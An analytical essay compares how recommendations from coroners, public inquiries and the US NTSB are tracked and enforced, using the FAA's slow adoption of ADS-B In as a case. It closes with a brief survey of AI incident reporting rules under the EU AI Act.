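Suppose six coroners around the country had each warned a local hospital about the same faulty alarm. *Collating* would put the six reports in one place. *Analysing* would show that they concerned one product, so that somebody could write to the manufacturer. *Following up* would mean asking each hospital, perhaps a year later, whether it had replaced the alarms and what evidence it had. At present, a volunteer, a researcher or a bereaved parent might do any of this work, but it is also possible that nobody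 does it.

It is less clear how much power the body would have. It might do little more than write letters and publish the answers. But the campaign also wants a mechanism that would "have teeth" and enough power to enforce action, according to The Justice Gap's *New campaign to fix the 'illusion of accountability' in Inquests*. Much of the disagreement about the proposal depends on which kind of body people have in mind.

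More than 70 civil society organisations support the idea, as does the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England. HSSIB's *Mental health inpatient settings* recommended that the health department create a mechanism to monitor recommendations, including those in coroners' reports, until organisations have implemented them. In May 2025 the department replied that it would design one by autumn 2025. HSSIB's log of the recommendation includes this reply but no record that the department has done so.

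In early 2025, ministers were considering a dedicated parliamentary committee or an audit role to follow up on inquiry recommendations, according to PoliticsHome's *Ministers Poised To Demand Inquiry Recommendations Are Enforced* (2025), but were wary of creating another regulator while trying to cut bureaucracy. They expected to announce the mechanism together with the Hillsborough Law, a bill that would require public officials to tell the truth about disasters. When MPs first debated the bill in November 2025, the Prime Minister said only that there needed to be "a better way" of making sure that people follow inquiries through.

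Campaigners then tried to add the mechanism, or at least a first step towards it, to the bill. New Clause 5, from the chair of the Justice Select Committee, Andy Slaughter, would require the government to review the merits of an independent mechanism within six months of the bill becoming law. New Clause 6 would require public authorities to monitor how openly their own officials respond to recommendations. Westminster Brief's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* records that both were up for debate on 14 July 2026. MPs approved the bill that day, and Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected the House of Lords to pass it within weeks. At the end of October, PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) still described it as a bill. Three years after INQUEST launched its campaign, Parliament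 had got no further than debating whether to require a review of the mechanism.

The government has made more progress on public inquiries, the large investigations that ministers set up after disasters. Pinsent Masons' *Government commits to public inquiry recommendations transparency* describes how the government, in its response to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, accepted recommendations to make it easier to see whether it carries out what inquiries propose. That may well help, but only a handful of inquiries run at a time, while coroners issue hundreds of prevention reports each year.

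### How the Covid-19 Inquiry chases replies

One inquiry already does some of what the campaigners want. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* sets out what the Inquiry does if an institution fails to publish a response to its recommendations. After an earlier approach, the Inquiry writes again to ask for publication "imminently". If that fails, it sends a third letter expressing disappointment and publicly announces that it has written. It then asks the institution to explain why it has not responded, announces that request too, and publishes the explanation on its website.

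The procedure costs little, and each step makes it a little more embarrassing for an institution not to reply. By the end, an institution that refuses to discuss the recommendation has to explain why. Whoever sends the letters doesn't need the power to give orders.

The Inquiry chases only the publication of a response, so an institution could end the correspondence by publishing something vague. The UK government and the devolved administrations are to publish updates on their progress after that every May and November, starting in November 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), last updated on 27 November 2026, links to a dashboard on implementation. The governments write these updates about themselves, so the updates aren't verification.

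In September 2026, bereaved families launched their own tracker of the Covid Inquiry's recommendations. *Why we've launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* (2026), by Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK, explains that what matters to them is whether the Inquiry leads to changes that prevent the same mistakes. Their work is admirable, but a government that has just spent years on an inquiry should not need bereaved families to check what came of it.

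An inquiry also ends, and then nobody is left to chase replies. Earlier inquiries had to improvise. A briefing by Ireton lists the Infected Blood Inquiry, which delayed closing until the government had responded, and the Soham Inquiry, which informally reconvened to assess progress. A permanent body wouldn't need such workarounds.

### Would tracking be worth it?

Clyde & Co expect reluctance to give an enforcement role to a coroner service that is already short of money and staff. INQUEST responds that failing to learn is expensive too. Public inquiries have cost more than £730 million since 2005, including £130 million in 2023–24, and INQUEST argues that a mechanism might have saved lives and avoided some legal proceedings. That is possible, but its briefing doesn't estimate what the mechanism would cost or how many inquiries it would prevent.

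A rough calculation suggests that basic tracking would be affordable. Coroners sent 654 prevention reports in 2025. In the anticoagulant and opioid studies, each report went to about 1.6 recipients on average. At that rate, there would be just over 1,000 replies a year. If an official spent half a day on each, checking that it had arrived and contained a clear commitment, two or three full-time staff could do the work. If each reply took three days, including a later request for evidence, the work would need about 14 staff. At £80,000 per person, they would cost roughly £1.1 million a year, less than 1% of what inquiries cost in 2023–24. Tracking recommendations from inquiries and other investigations would add to the cost, and sending inspectors to hospitals would add far more.

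Select committees, the groups of MPs who scrutinise government departments, have a poor record of following up inquiries, which weakens another objection, that they already provide adequate oversight. Addleshaw Goddard's *Why reform is needed* attributes this view to an official response to a House of Lords committee that wanted better monitoring of inquiries. INQUEST cites research by the Institute for Government, a think tank, which found that select committees followed up only six of 68 inquiries between 1990 and 2017. Committees that overlooked most of the country's largest investigations are very unlikely to follow up hundreds of coroners' reports a year.

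Box-ticking is a more serious worry. Hill Dickinson warn that replies risk being "performative", and that as coroners send more reports, each one may get less attention from executives. Tracking could easily make this worse. If the tracker counts a new training course as a success, hospitals will hold training courses. A safety manager who has to update a spreadsheet for three bodies also has less time to fix problems. Richards herself told The Times that very few reports had led to meaningful change, and that when change did happen, the cause was often new leadership, intense media attention or a determined family. If she is right, an organisation that did not change after a coroner's report may not change because of a database entry either.

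The remedy is to track fewer replies and examine them more closely. A body that followed up one reply in ten, chosen partly at random, and asked for the purchase order or the revised protocol would learn more than a body that only logged every reply as received. Managers would not know which promises might be checked, so they would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

The Chief Coroner objects that coroners "are judges, not regulators", and says their lack of power after a report goes out is "as it should be". Clyde & Co quote her with some unease, because they think this lack of power could create a two-tier system in which conscientious organisations reply and others ignore the law. They also doubt that it is kind to write to bereaved families about a missing reply, as this may revive their distress in order to put pressure on somebody else.

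But her argument is about coroners. It doesn't rule out having a separate office write the letters, which would spare both the judge and the family from having to do it. The objection has more force against an office that could order a hospital to follow a recommendation. That office would have to decide whether the coroner was right, which requires medical expertise and sometimes means overruling the regulator that already inspects the hospital. It would need much less expertise if it could only ask what happened and publish the answer, and a hospital that thought the coroner was wrong could still say so.

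## The view that there should be fewer and better recommendations

When a hospital says that a coroner got it wrong, it is sometimes right, and a body that pressed it to act anyway would be pushing for a useless change. Some people who work in patient safety think this is common. They think recipients fail to act largely because they get too many recommendations, and because many of these would do little good or are impossible to carry out. If they are right, chasing replies more efficiently would mostly add to hospitals' paperwork.

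### More than a hospital can act on

The fullest statement of this view is *Recommendations but no action*, a 2024 review that HSSIB published on behalf of a group of national health bodies. Hospitals and other providers told the group that they were "swamped". Some had received hundreds of recommendations and did not know where to start. Some recommendations duplicated or contradicted others, partly because national bodies often investigate related problems without knowing about each other's work.

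A year later, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025) reported how many recommendations had accumulated. The Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into events at a Chester hospital where a nurse murdered babies, had found more than 1,400 earlier recommendations related to its subject, from 30 inquiries in 30 years. Reviews of maternity care had produced over 450 in five years. Hospitals were moving clinical staff into supervisory jobs to check that other clinical staff followed all the recommendations.

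Almost none of these recommendations included a cost estimate. HSSIB's group found that hospitals tend to act on recommendations that fit existing funding or a current political priority, so they may be slower to address a serious hazard that fits neither. HSSIB does not estimate the costs and benefits of its own recommendations either. One reason the group gave is that an investigator who leaves the choice of action to the recipient can't easily estimate its cost.

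Hospitals also told the group that they find it hard to refuse a safety recommendation, even one that doesn't suit their patients, because refusing looks defensive. This may help to explain the vague letters in Victoria, since a hospital that can't carry out a recommendation and is afraid to reject it has few options other than a polite reply.

The review is based on workshops and discussions, and it doesn't count how many recommendations a typical hospital receives or carries out. Providers also have an obvious interest in saying they get too many. But the Department's figures make their complaint easy to believe.

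HSSIB's group planned to develop shared guidance on writing recommendations, a searchable repository of existing recommendations and another of work in progress. It also wanted a monitoring system, with a multi-agency board where people could escalate recommendations that nobody had acted on. Organisations would support each other's recommendations instead of issuing their own versions.

A repository would reduce duplication of recommendations, but it wouldn't show a hospital which ones to act on first. NHS England's existing repository for maternity and newborn care contains 708 recommendations. The Department's review therefore proposed that the National Quality Board, an existing body that brings together national health organisations, should also rank recommendations, partly by cost-effectiveness, and monitor the ones it prioritises. Ranking is the more useful idea, but the review suggested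 that the chairs of the Care Quality Commission and NHS England could run the board together. Both organisations receive coroners' reports, so they would help decide which of the warnings sent to them could wait.

Coroners add little to the total number of recommendations, sending only a few hundred prevention reports a year across every kind of organisation, but one report can raise several concerns. Leary et al. (2021), in *A thematic analysis of the prevention of future deaths reports in healthcare*, counted 3,469 concerns in 710 reports, nearly five each. Coroners in England and Wales must by law send a report when certain conditions are met, so they can't hold one back because a hospital is busy.

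Some wasted recommendations are avoidable. In New Zealand, Jennifer Moore of the University of Otago found that 324 of 1,644 coroners' recommendations were identical repeats and that 72 did not go to any identifiable organisation. It is unclear who would have replied to one of the 72, which a coroner directed to "all white-baiters", the people who net tiny fish in the country's rivers (Medical Xpress, 2014).

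### Macrae's eight problems

In *Why safety recommendations don't (always) work* (2025), the safety researcher Carl Macrae treats the volume of recommendations as one of eight problems. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Recipients get more recommendations than they can handle | A ward manager receives 60 in a year and has time for ten |
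| Rigour | Weak analysis directs effort to the wrong place | A hospital replaces its drug pumps after a death that a wrong prescription caused |
| Specificity | The recommendation is too vague, or too narrow | "Improve communication", or "move the sign on Ward 4" |
| Integration | The investigator ignores other work | Staff redesign a paper form a month before a computer system replaces it |
| Improvement | A ready-made answer stops the recipient from finding a better one | Staff add the checklist and never ask why the alarm failed |
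| Management | Outsiders manage by recommendation, and local safety skills wither | A safety team stops looking for hazards and waits for the next report |
| Compliance | Orders lead to box-ticking | Every nurse clicks through a slide show without reading it |
| Accountability | Nobody is clearly responsible for the change | Three departments each assume that another is buying the new alarms |

Fixing one of these problems can easily make another worse. An investigator who orders a named manager to install a certain alarm by June has made someone accountable, but has also made box-ticking more likely and given the manager no reason to look for a better alarm. On specificity, Macrae says the level of detail should suit the kind of action expected. That is sensible, but a coroner writing a report would still have to guess how much detail to include.

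### Why so many recommendations are for training

Safety specialists often rank measures by how little they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. Suppose a nurse injects a concentrated drug that should have been diluted first, and the patient dies. The strongest measure is to stop keeping the concentrated form on the ward, because then nobody there can inject it. Another strong measure is to redesign the bottle so that an ordinary syringe doesn't fit it. A checklist is weaker, since a nurse in a hurry can skip it. Training and reminders are the weakest, because they only work if every nurse, including those who join later, remembers them even when tired.

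In *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare* (2025), William Lea used a ranking of this kind to sort 4,579 recommendations from hospitals' own investigations in several countries. Of the 3,262 that fitted the ranking, 223 (7%) were strong, 919 (28%) medium and 2,120 (65%) weak. Another 656 were too vague or unclear to classify. Training was the most common recommendation, with 1,257 examples.

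These were not coroners' recommendations, but the Victorian survey found much the same emphasis on training and very few changes to equipment.

Lea, a hospital doctor, suggests several reasons for this. Investigators often have no method for turning findings into recommendations, and none of the 11 studies he reviewed described one. At his own hospital trust, a senior clinician usually investigated alone. In 40 of the trust's reports, Lea found that 82 of the 115 contributing factors concerned individuals' mistakes or their immediate circumstances. An investigator who concludes that a nurse forgot something will probably recommend reminding the nurses. Hospital investigators may also recommend only what they think the hospital can change, which rules out redesigning the manufacturer's bottle.

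Another possible reason is outcome bias, judging a decision by how things turned out. Lea and his colleagues tested this on 212 people, including 41 experts in patient safety. Each person read about three incidents and the findings of an investigation into each. The events leading up to an incident were the same in every version, but the patient either came to little or no harm, was severely harmed, or died. One scenario came from Lea's own career. He had forgotten to tell the night doctor about a chest X-ray, and because the patient was fine, a senior colleague told him not to worry and nobody investigated.

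When the patient died, participants rated the staff as slightly more responsible, at 3.25 out of 5 compared with 2.99 when there was little or no harm. Ten of the 41 experts chose at least one punitive recommendation after a death, compared with six when there was little or no harm. The differences are small, and people choosing from a list online may behave differently from investigators. But coroners only see cases in which somebody died, so if they share this bias, it would be at its strongest in their work.

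Judging investigators by how often recipients follow their advice could push them further toward easy recommendations. McDonald, Crampton and Crengle (2026), in *How to make effective health recommendations*, reviewed 11 studies of recommendations by coroners, public inquiries and similar bodies, and found that recipients tended to implement the cheap and easy ones. A coroner who wanted a high implementation rate could therefore keep recommending training courses. The Victorian survey has this weakness, as does any tracker that counts completed actions, because a reminder email counts as much as a redesigned bottle.

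The ranking also has problems. It came from other industries, and Lea found little evidence that it predicts what works in hospitals. None of his 11 studies fully reported whether the same incidents happened again. The version he used rates improving an existing policy as a medium measure and writing a new one as weak, which seems rather arbitrary. Some hazards also have no strong remedy. If a doctor misses a rare disease, training may be the best option. The ranking is most convincing for physical hazards. Still, when an investigator proposes training, it is a good reason to ask whether anyone considered changing the equipment.

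Lea also asked a panel of investigators, researchers, affected patients and relatives, and other experts what a good investigation looks like. After three rounds of questionnaires, they reached consensus on 84 criteria, including that recommendations should follow from the evidence and look beyond individual staff. One of the 84 is finishing within 45 days, which the panel mostly agreed was *not* a sign of a good investigation. The list is useful, but satisfying all of it might take much longer than 45 days.

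### What coroners leave out

In a 2012 study that McDonald and colleagues discuss, Bugeja and colleagues tested Victorian coroners' recommendations from 2000 to 2005 against principles of injury prevention. They looked for seven elements: the population at risk, the contributing factors, the countermeasure, the level at which to intervene, an implementation strategy, the responsible organisation and a time frame. About 70% of the recommendations had at least four of them. Coroners specified a countermeasure in around 95% of the recommendations, but less often said who should carry it out or by when.

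The same study complicates the case for fewer recommendations. Coroners made them in only about 6% of deaths from external causes, such as crashes and drownings, and the researchers thought the system was wasting some of its power to prevent deaths.

Québec's coroners did better on a similar test, except in setting time frames. *Insights from coronial recommendations for preventing natural deaths in sport and recreation* found six of the seven elements in at least 80% of recommendations, but a time frame in only 11.7%. Recipients in Québec had no duty to reply until November 2022, which may be why coroners rarely set one. Adding a deadline is probably the easiest way for any coroner to improve a recommendation. Without one, an organisation can truthfully answer "not yet" for years.

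Coroners also ask for very little in many of their recommendations. McDonald and colleagues report that in 49% of the recommendations in one New Zealand study, coroners asked organisations only to review what they did, or asked for publicity about an issue. An organisation can comply with soft recommendations like these without changing anything, and Sutherland and colleagues called them a "free pass".

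Coroners might write better recommendations if they spoke to the recipients first. The Queensland Ombudsman examined 72 inquest reports from 2002 and 2003 and found that the state's procedures did not ensure that agencies heard about an inquest in time to provide relevant information. New Zealand organisations complained that coroners expected them to change because of a single death, and said they were more likely to act when the coroner referred to similar cases. This is a fair request, and a searchable database would make similar cases easy for coroners to find.

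### Who should choose the remedy?

Coroners in England and Wales are not allowed to make recommendations, so the call for better ones doesn't apply to them. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *PFD Report Template* (2026) has a section headed "Action should be taken", but its text is already filled in and the coroner doesn't name the action. The text says that there is a significant risk of future deaths unless the recipients act, and that they have the power to do so.

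Britain's air accident investigators chose a similar approach. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch made hundreds of recommendations, many of them telling organisations quite directly what to do. It told HSSIB's group that it now describes the risk and the outcome it wants, and leaves the solution to the recipient, who is often better placed to find one. It also doesn't repeat a rejected recommendation unless it has new evidence. Lea's panel mostly agreed with this approach, and thought recommendations should not skip straight to a solution.

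The best argument for leaving the remedy open is that a specific recommendation can be wrong. After a 31-year-old New Zealand woman who drank large amounts of Coca-Cola every day died of cardiac arrest, a coroner recommended warning labels on soft drinks. News organisations around the world covered the story, nobody introduced the labels, and people now use the case as an example of coroners "getting it wrong". The mistake was embarrassing but probably harmless. It would have been worse if the recipients had followed the recommendation. When an organisation carries out a bad recommendation, it spends the money and the hazard remains, but people stop looking for a better answer because the recommendation is recorded as "implemented".

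On the other hand, a coroner's report that only states a concern is easy to answer vaguely. HSSIB's group spoke to a family whose son had died aged 22 months. The coroner had sent a prevention report to six national bodies, and all six replied. The family found the replies "generic" and thought each body was passing responsibility to another. They had not realised they had no way to challenge a poor reply. If the coroner had asked one of the bodies to do a specific thing, it would at least have had to say whether it would.

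McDonald and colleagues found that recipients were more likely to implement recommendations that clearly identified a problem and a solution, particularly one that a single organisation could carry out. This favours specific recommendations, but not decisively, because investigators who know enough to propose a clear solution have probably also investigated better, and the solution may have been cheaper too.

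A reasonable compromise is for the investigator to specify the result and the deadline and let the recipient choose the method. For the concentrated drug, the investigator could say that by March it should be impossible for a nurse on a general ward to inject it undiluted by mistake. The hospital could remove the drug, buy it ready-diluted or find another solution, but a training course would not meet the requirement. An inspector could check in April whether the change had worked. If the investigator has good evidence for a particular remedy, for instance because other hospitals already use it, the report should mention it and let the hospital explain why it prefers something else.

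This works less well for hazards like poor communication between two teams, where it is hard to describe a result that anyone could check. It might also need a small change to the English rules, although telling a hospital what has to stop happening is quite different from telling it how to stop it.

### Does bad advice excuse inaction?

Criticising recommendations can give recipients an excuse for not acting on them. In *Review finds safety recommendations system 'untenable'* (2024), the Patient Safety Commissioner, England's official advocate for patients on safety, welcomed HSSIB's review but emphasised inaction, calling it unacceptable that findings which could prevent harm "can be neglected for decades". Sutherland and colleagues note that critics have attacked some coroners' recommendations as impractical or poorly evidenced, but that the most common worry, raised in one public inquiry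 after another, is that organisations ignore them.

Recipients in the Victorian survey hardly ever rejected a recommendation for being unclear, so clearer wording would have led them to accept very few more. This supports the sceptics on one point. But the survey could not distinguish rejections caused by bad recommendations from those caused by what Sutherland and colleagues called "poor choices and obstinacy among recipient organisations".

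Organisations do ignore good advice. McDonald and colleagues refer to useful recommendations that recipients ignored until significantly more people had died. They also describe how the same recommendations to change the law succeeded in Tasmania and failed in Victoria. Their quality can't explain the different results, but one significant difference was that Tasmania had extensive media coverage and persistent lobbying. Publicity isn't enough on its own, since a publicised recommendation to put warning labels on soft drinks in New Zealand was not adopted.

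Quality still matters to people who mainly blame the recipients, because a good recommendation is harder to evade. If the coroner asks a hospital before the inquest ends whether a measure is feasible, and the hospital says yes, it can't easily call the measure impractical three months later. The coroner should also say which recommendation matters most. McDonald and colleagues worry that an organisation given a mix of easy and difficult recommendations will carry out the easy ones, put off the rest and announce that it has implemented "most" of them. For example, a hospital that runs four training courses but leaves the concentrated drug on the ward could truthfully report that it had carried out four of the coroner's five recommendations.

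## The view that recommendations need a regulator able to give orders

A regulator could order that hospital to take the concentrated drug off the ward. People who want every important recommendation backed by an order doubt that publicity, reminders or better drafting will do much to get the expensive ones carried out. A safety measure often costs one organisation a lot and mostly benefits other people, and a company that pays for it may lose business to a competitor that doesn't. An order removes that disadvantage because the competitor has to pay too. It can also work before anyone issues it, since a manager who expects an order next year has little reason to refuse a request today.

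Coroners have no power to give orders, so their record is a poor test of this view. American aviation is a better one, because it has an investigator that can only recommend, a regulator that can bind every airline, and almost sixty years of records on how the regulator responded.

### From a crash to a binding rule

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and the more serious accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water. It decides the probable cause and recommends changes to whoever could make them. It can make recommendations before an investigation ends. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Within six weeks the board sent urgent recommendations about the helicopter route, and according to the NTSB's *Annual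 Report to Congress 2025*, the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately.

The Secretary did not have to, because the law requires only an answer, though it is stricter about that answer than the coroners' rules are. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary 90 days to tell the board whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The Secretary must give a timetable for anything the department adopts and reasons for anything it refuses, and the board puts the answer in a free public database. A July order from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. It also requires the department's agencies to meet with the board at least quarterly and to report serious disagreements to the department's policy office.

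The statute refers to refusing a recommendation, but the new order directs agencies to "identify barriers" to adopting it. This part of the order is less welcome because an agency could easily describe a barrier at length without admitting that it has refused.

This deadline binds only the Secretary. The board asks manufacturers, airlines and all other recipients to reply within the same 90 days, but it can't require them to. NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* uses the wording of a request, "Please respond," at the start of its advice to recipients.

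The board's staff then evaluate the response and draft a grade, which the board members review and approve. The grade marks the recommendation as open or closed, and the response as acceptable or unacceptable. While a recommendation stays open, the board expects an update at least once a year, and it will accept a different remedy that achieves the same result. In 2025 the staff reviewed 132 responses, held 62 meetings with recipients and followed up 138 times by email or phone.

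The board evidently read the replies closely. It had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, to remind its inspectors of the risks when an airline undergoes upheaval such as a merger or heavy staff turnover. The FAA answered that it had covered the accident in a daily broadcast to its employees. The board pointed out that the broadcast predated the recommendation and did not emphasise the relevant guidance, and it closed the recommendation with the FAA's response marked unacceptable. An English coroner who received the same reply could have passed it to another body, but could not have asked the FAA to try again.

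The grade is still a fairly weak form of verification. The NTSB's *status definitions*, archived in 2008, count an action as complete when the recipient's response indicates that it is. Someone independent judges the evidence, which doesn't happen with coroners' reports, but the definition doesn't require anyone to check on site that the action was taken.

The FAA can then turn the advice into law. It can write a regulation for all operators or, if a type of aircraft has a dangerous fault, issue an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly the aircraft until the owner has dealt with it. Often no order is needed. In 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard, because a small lock ring was missing from its tail controls. The manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, rewrote its maintenance manual so that mechanics must fit a new ring whenever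 they take the part apart. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* records that the board closed the matter in April 2026.

### Who follows the board's advice

Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed. The rate has hardly changed in decades. The board's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008.

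The fairest Victorian figure to compare with aviation's 82% is the 73% of recommendations where the recipient had acted or decided to act for any reason. The survey's 37% for recommendations that recipients implemented is a worse match, because the board's grade records mainly whether the action happened and much less about why. Even the 73% comparison may be slightly unfair to the board, which has a separate grade for recipients that had already complied before the recommendation arrived, according to an archived list of definitions from the NTSB. Aviation probably does better than Victoria's coroners did, though by much less than the difference between 82% and 37%. The regulator's powers may not be the reason, since the board also employs engineers, specialises in transport and follows up with recipients for years.

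The figures for 2025 suggest something more awkward for this view.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Still open with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Other federal transport bodies and the Coast Guard | 27 | 1 | 137 |
| All other recipients | 77 | 5 | Not given |

Recipients outside these federal bodies, among them companies, states and trade associations, did what the board wanted in 77 of 82 closed cases. The FAA did so in nine of 15. It has the power to give orders, but it was one of the bodies least willing to take the board's advice. These figures cover a single year, and another page of the board's website gives lower totals for that year without explaining the difference. The FAA also gets harder requests, since changing a federal regulation takes far more work than changing a manual. Companies may cooperate because they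 know the FAA could order them to act. Even so, the arrangement seems to work better on companies than on the FAA.

The last column also shows why the acceptance rate makes all recipients look more responsive than they are. The rate leaves out recommendations still in dispute, and the federal transport bodies and the Coast Guard had 197 of those at the end of 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, had no recommendations closed as unacceptable that year, but it had 62 open recommendations where the board considered its response unacceptable.

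*Up in the Air*, by the journalists Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, found a similar pattern over a longer period. It analysed the 1,396 aviation recommendations that the board had sent to the FAA since 2000. Nearly a quarter had ended either in a refusal that the board considered unacceptable or in a newer recommendation after another crash. Of the 187 still open, 15 had been open for more than ten years.

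### Seventeen years of asking for a traffic display

Most aircraft in busy American airspace must carry ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts their position. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and shows the pilot nearby aircraft. The board began pressing for it in February 2008, when the FAA was writing a rule that would require only ADS-B Out.

In 2019 two sightseeing planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, and six people died. In 2021 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that all charter and commuter aircraft carry equipment that broadcasts their position and receives the positions of other aircraft. The Air Current traced the response through official letters. The FAA agreed that such systems "contribute to aviation safety" but preferred to encourage operators to install them voluntarily, because a rule could take several years. The board replied in 2022 that voluntary installation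 was not enough. The FAA took almost a year and a half to answer, then wrote that its existing requirements were adequate and that it would not pursue additional ones. It repeated this position in 2024.

The collision near Washington came the following January. In *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* (Homendy, 2026), the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that with ADS-B In, the helicopter pilots would have heard an alert 48 seconds before the impact, when in fact they had no alert. The jet's pilots would have had 59 seconds of warning instead of 19.5. Nobody can be certain that the crews would have used the extra time well, but they would have had ample time to turn.

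The board finished its investigation in January 2026 and issued 50 recommendations. The FAA published its replies in May, on the last day of its 90-day limit. It said it had fully dealt with seven of the nearly three dozen recommendations addressed to it, and for many of the others it said only that it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" them. It promised to start writing a rule on ADS-B In but gave no date. A legal deadline evidently gets replies written on time, but they can still be as vague as the ones in Victoria. In July, Homendy complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that the country was no closer to fixing many of the gaps behind the crash.

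Congress may now settle the matter. On 17 November 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate transport committees agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on every aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out, according to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026). The deal isn't law yet. The rules for military aircraft also remain unresolved, which is important because one of the two aircraft belonged to the Army.

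The FAA had the power to compel airlines to fit this equipment for all of those years. It could have started writing a rule in 2008 but did not want to. Supporters of giving regulators the power to issue orders can reply that the FAA also needed somebody above it, and that Congress has now compelled it to act. That is true, and it has happened before. In 1969, after a collision over Indiana killed 83 people, the board asked for a collision-avoidance system in all civil aircraft, and by Homendy's account it took two decades and an act of Congress for the FAA to bring one in. But Congress can't do this for the hundreds of recommendations that no famous disaster has made urgent.

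The FAA was reluctant partly because of cost. Randy Babbitt, who ran it from 2009 to 2011, told Featherston and colleagues that the agency's rules must pass a cost-benefit analysis, whereas the board may recommend whatever it likes. The journalists found the word "cost" in the letters concerning 90 of the recommendations where the board thought the FAA's response unacceptable. Homendy answers that a receiver for a small plane costs a few hundred dollars and that American Airlines has already fitted ADS-B In to more than 300 of its jets. She may well be right about this equipment, but Babbitt's point still holds for recommendations in general. A regulator that adopted every safety measure regardless of price would make flying so expensive that some people would drive instead, which is more dangerous.

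### What compulsion could spoil

Giving the investigator itself the power to issue orders would at least remove the years of correspondence. There are three decent arguments against it.

People may stop talking to a regulator that can give orders. Suppose an engineer knows that a colleague switched off an alarm before an accident. If the person asking questions can ground the fleet or fine the company, the engineer will probably bring a lawyer and answer as briefly as possible. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, reports the same worry about AI, that punitive regimes discourage companies from disclosing incidents at all. The experts also thought that purely mandatory reporting could lead companies to file poor reports just to comply, and that under purely voluntary reporting companies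 would leave out serious harms.

An order can also lock in a mediocre remedy. The collision-avoidance system that Congress forced on the FAA did not prevent the 2025 crash. A newer version exists, but the FAA would not commit to requiring it until the industry had worked through new technical standards, so it may be years before most airliners have it. Something similar may have happened with ADS-B, because once the FAA required the broadcasting half, it could point to that rule as sufficient. Aircraft stay in service for decades, and the delay is tolerable for some equipment, but a rule that specified a safeguard for one generation of AI models could be useless before it took effect.

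Pride also makes an investigator who has spent a year on a crash unlikely to be the best judge of objections to the resulting advice. Homendy says that all 50 recommendations from the Washington collision must be implemented. When the House drafted a bill in response to the crash, the NTSB (2026) wrote to House committees to object that the bill would not carry out many of those recommendations. The board was entitled to object and was probably right about ADS-B In. But at present it has to persuade somebody. If it could impose all 50, nobody would be in a position to notice that one of them was a mistake.

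### Keeping the investigator away from the orders

Congress addressed much of this in 1974 by moving the board out of the transport department entirely. It reasoned that the department runs and regulates much of the transport system, so an accident may expose the department's own failings, and an investigator inside it could hardly be objective about them.

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet after take-off from Portland, because four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the plane. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its workers, but it also found that the FAA's ineffective enforcement had contributed. If the FAA had investigated the accident, it would have had to criticize its own enforcement.

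Separation also helps with candour, since the investigator can't punish anyone for what they say. US law adds to this protection by keeping the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. The protection is partial, because the FAA can read the published report and act on it. The board and the FAA are also not fully separate. The board hears appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended, and according to Featherston and colleagues, its limited budget forces it to work closely with the FAA on investigations.

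Review by a regulator is slow but valuable, because if a recommendation proposes a poor remedy, the regulator can examine it before anybody has to obey it. The regulator can ask what the measure costs, consult the companies and find a cheaper way to get the same result.

Separation does least to counter pride, because the board still grades the responses to its own recommendations. At least one of the six FAA refusals that the board closed in 2025 concerned a question on which reasonable people could differ: whether the FAA should define "aerial photography" in its regulations or leave inspectors to interpret it. The board still graded that refusal unacceptable. An outsider should therefore read "unacceptable" as the opinion of one party to a disagreement. The remedy is a third party who sees both sides. In the United States, this is Congress. It receives the board's reasons for every such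 grade given to a federal transport agency and, each year, the department's explanation of the airline recommendations it has refused or not finished.

### AI incident laws in December 2026

AI governance, like aviation, has both technical experts and regulators, but few formal channels connect them. The Future Society's experts observed that the government institutes that test AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have the expertise but no power to compel anyone, while regulators have powers but too few people who understand the models. Giving the institutes enforcement powers could backfire, because developers let them examine unreleased models voluntarily and might stop.

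The European Union has the strongest powers. Article 73 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. If one causes a serious incident, the provider must tell the national authority within 15 days, or within ten if somebody has died and two if critical infrastructure is badly disrupted. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider then investigates its own system, but it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before informing the authority. The authority can require a dangerous system to be withdrawn or recalled.

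The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A duty to report incidents in high-risk systems is of limited use until the other duties on those systems apply.

Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission's power to enforce this duty dates from August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market.

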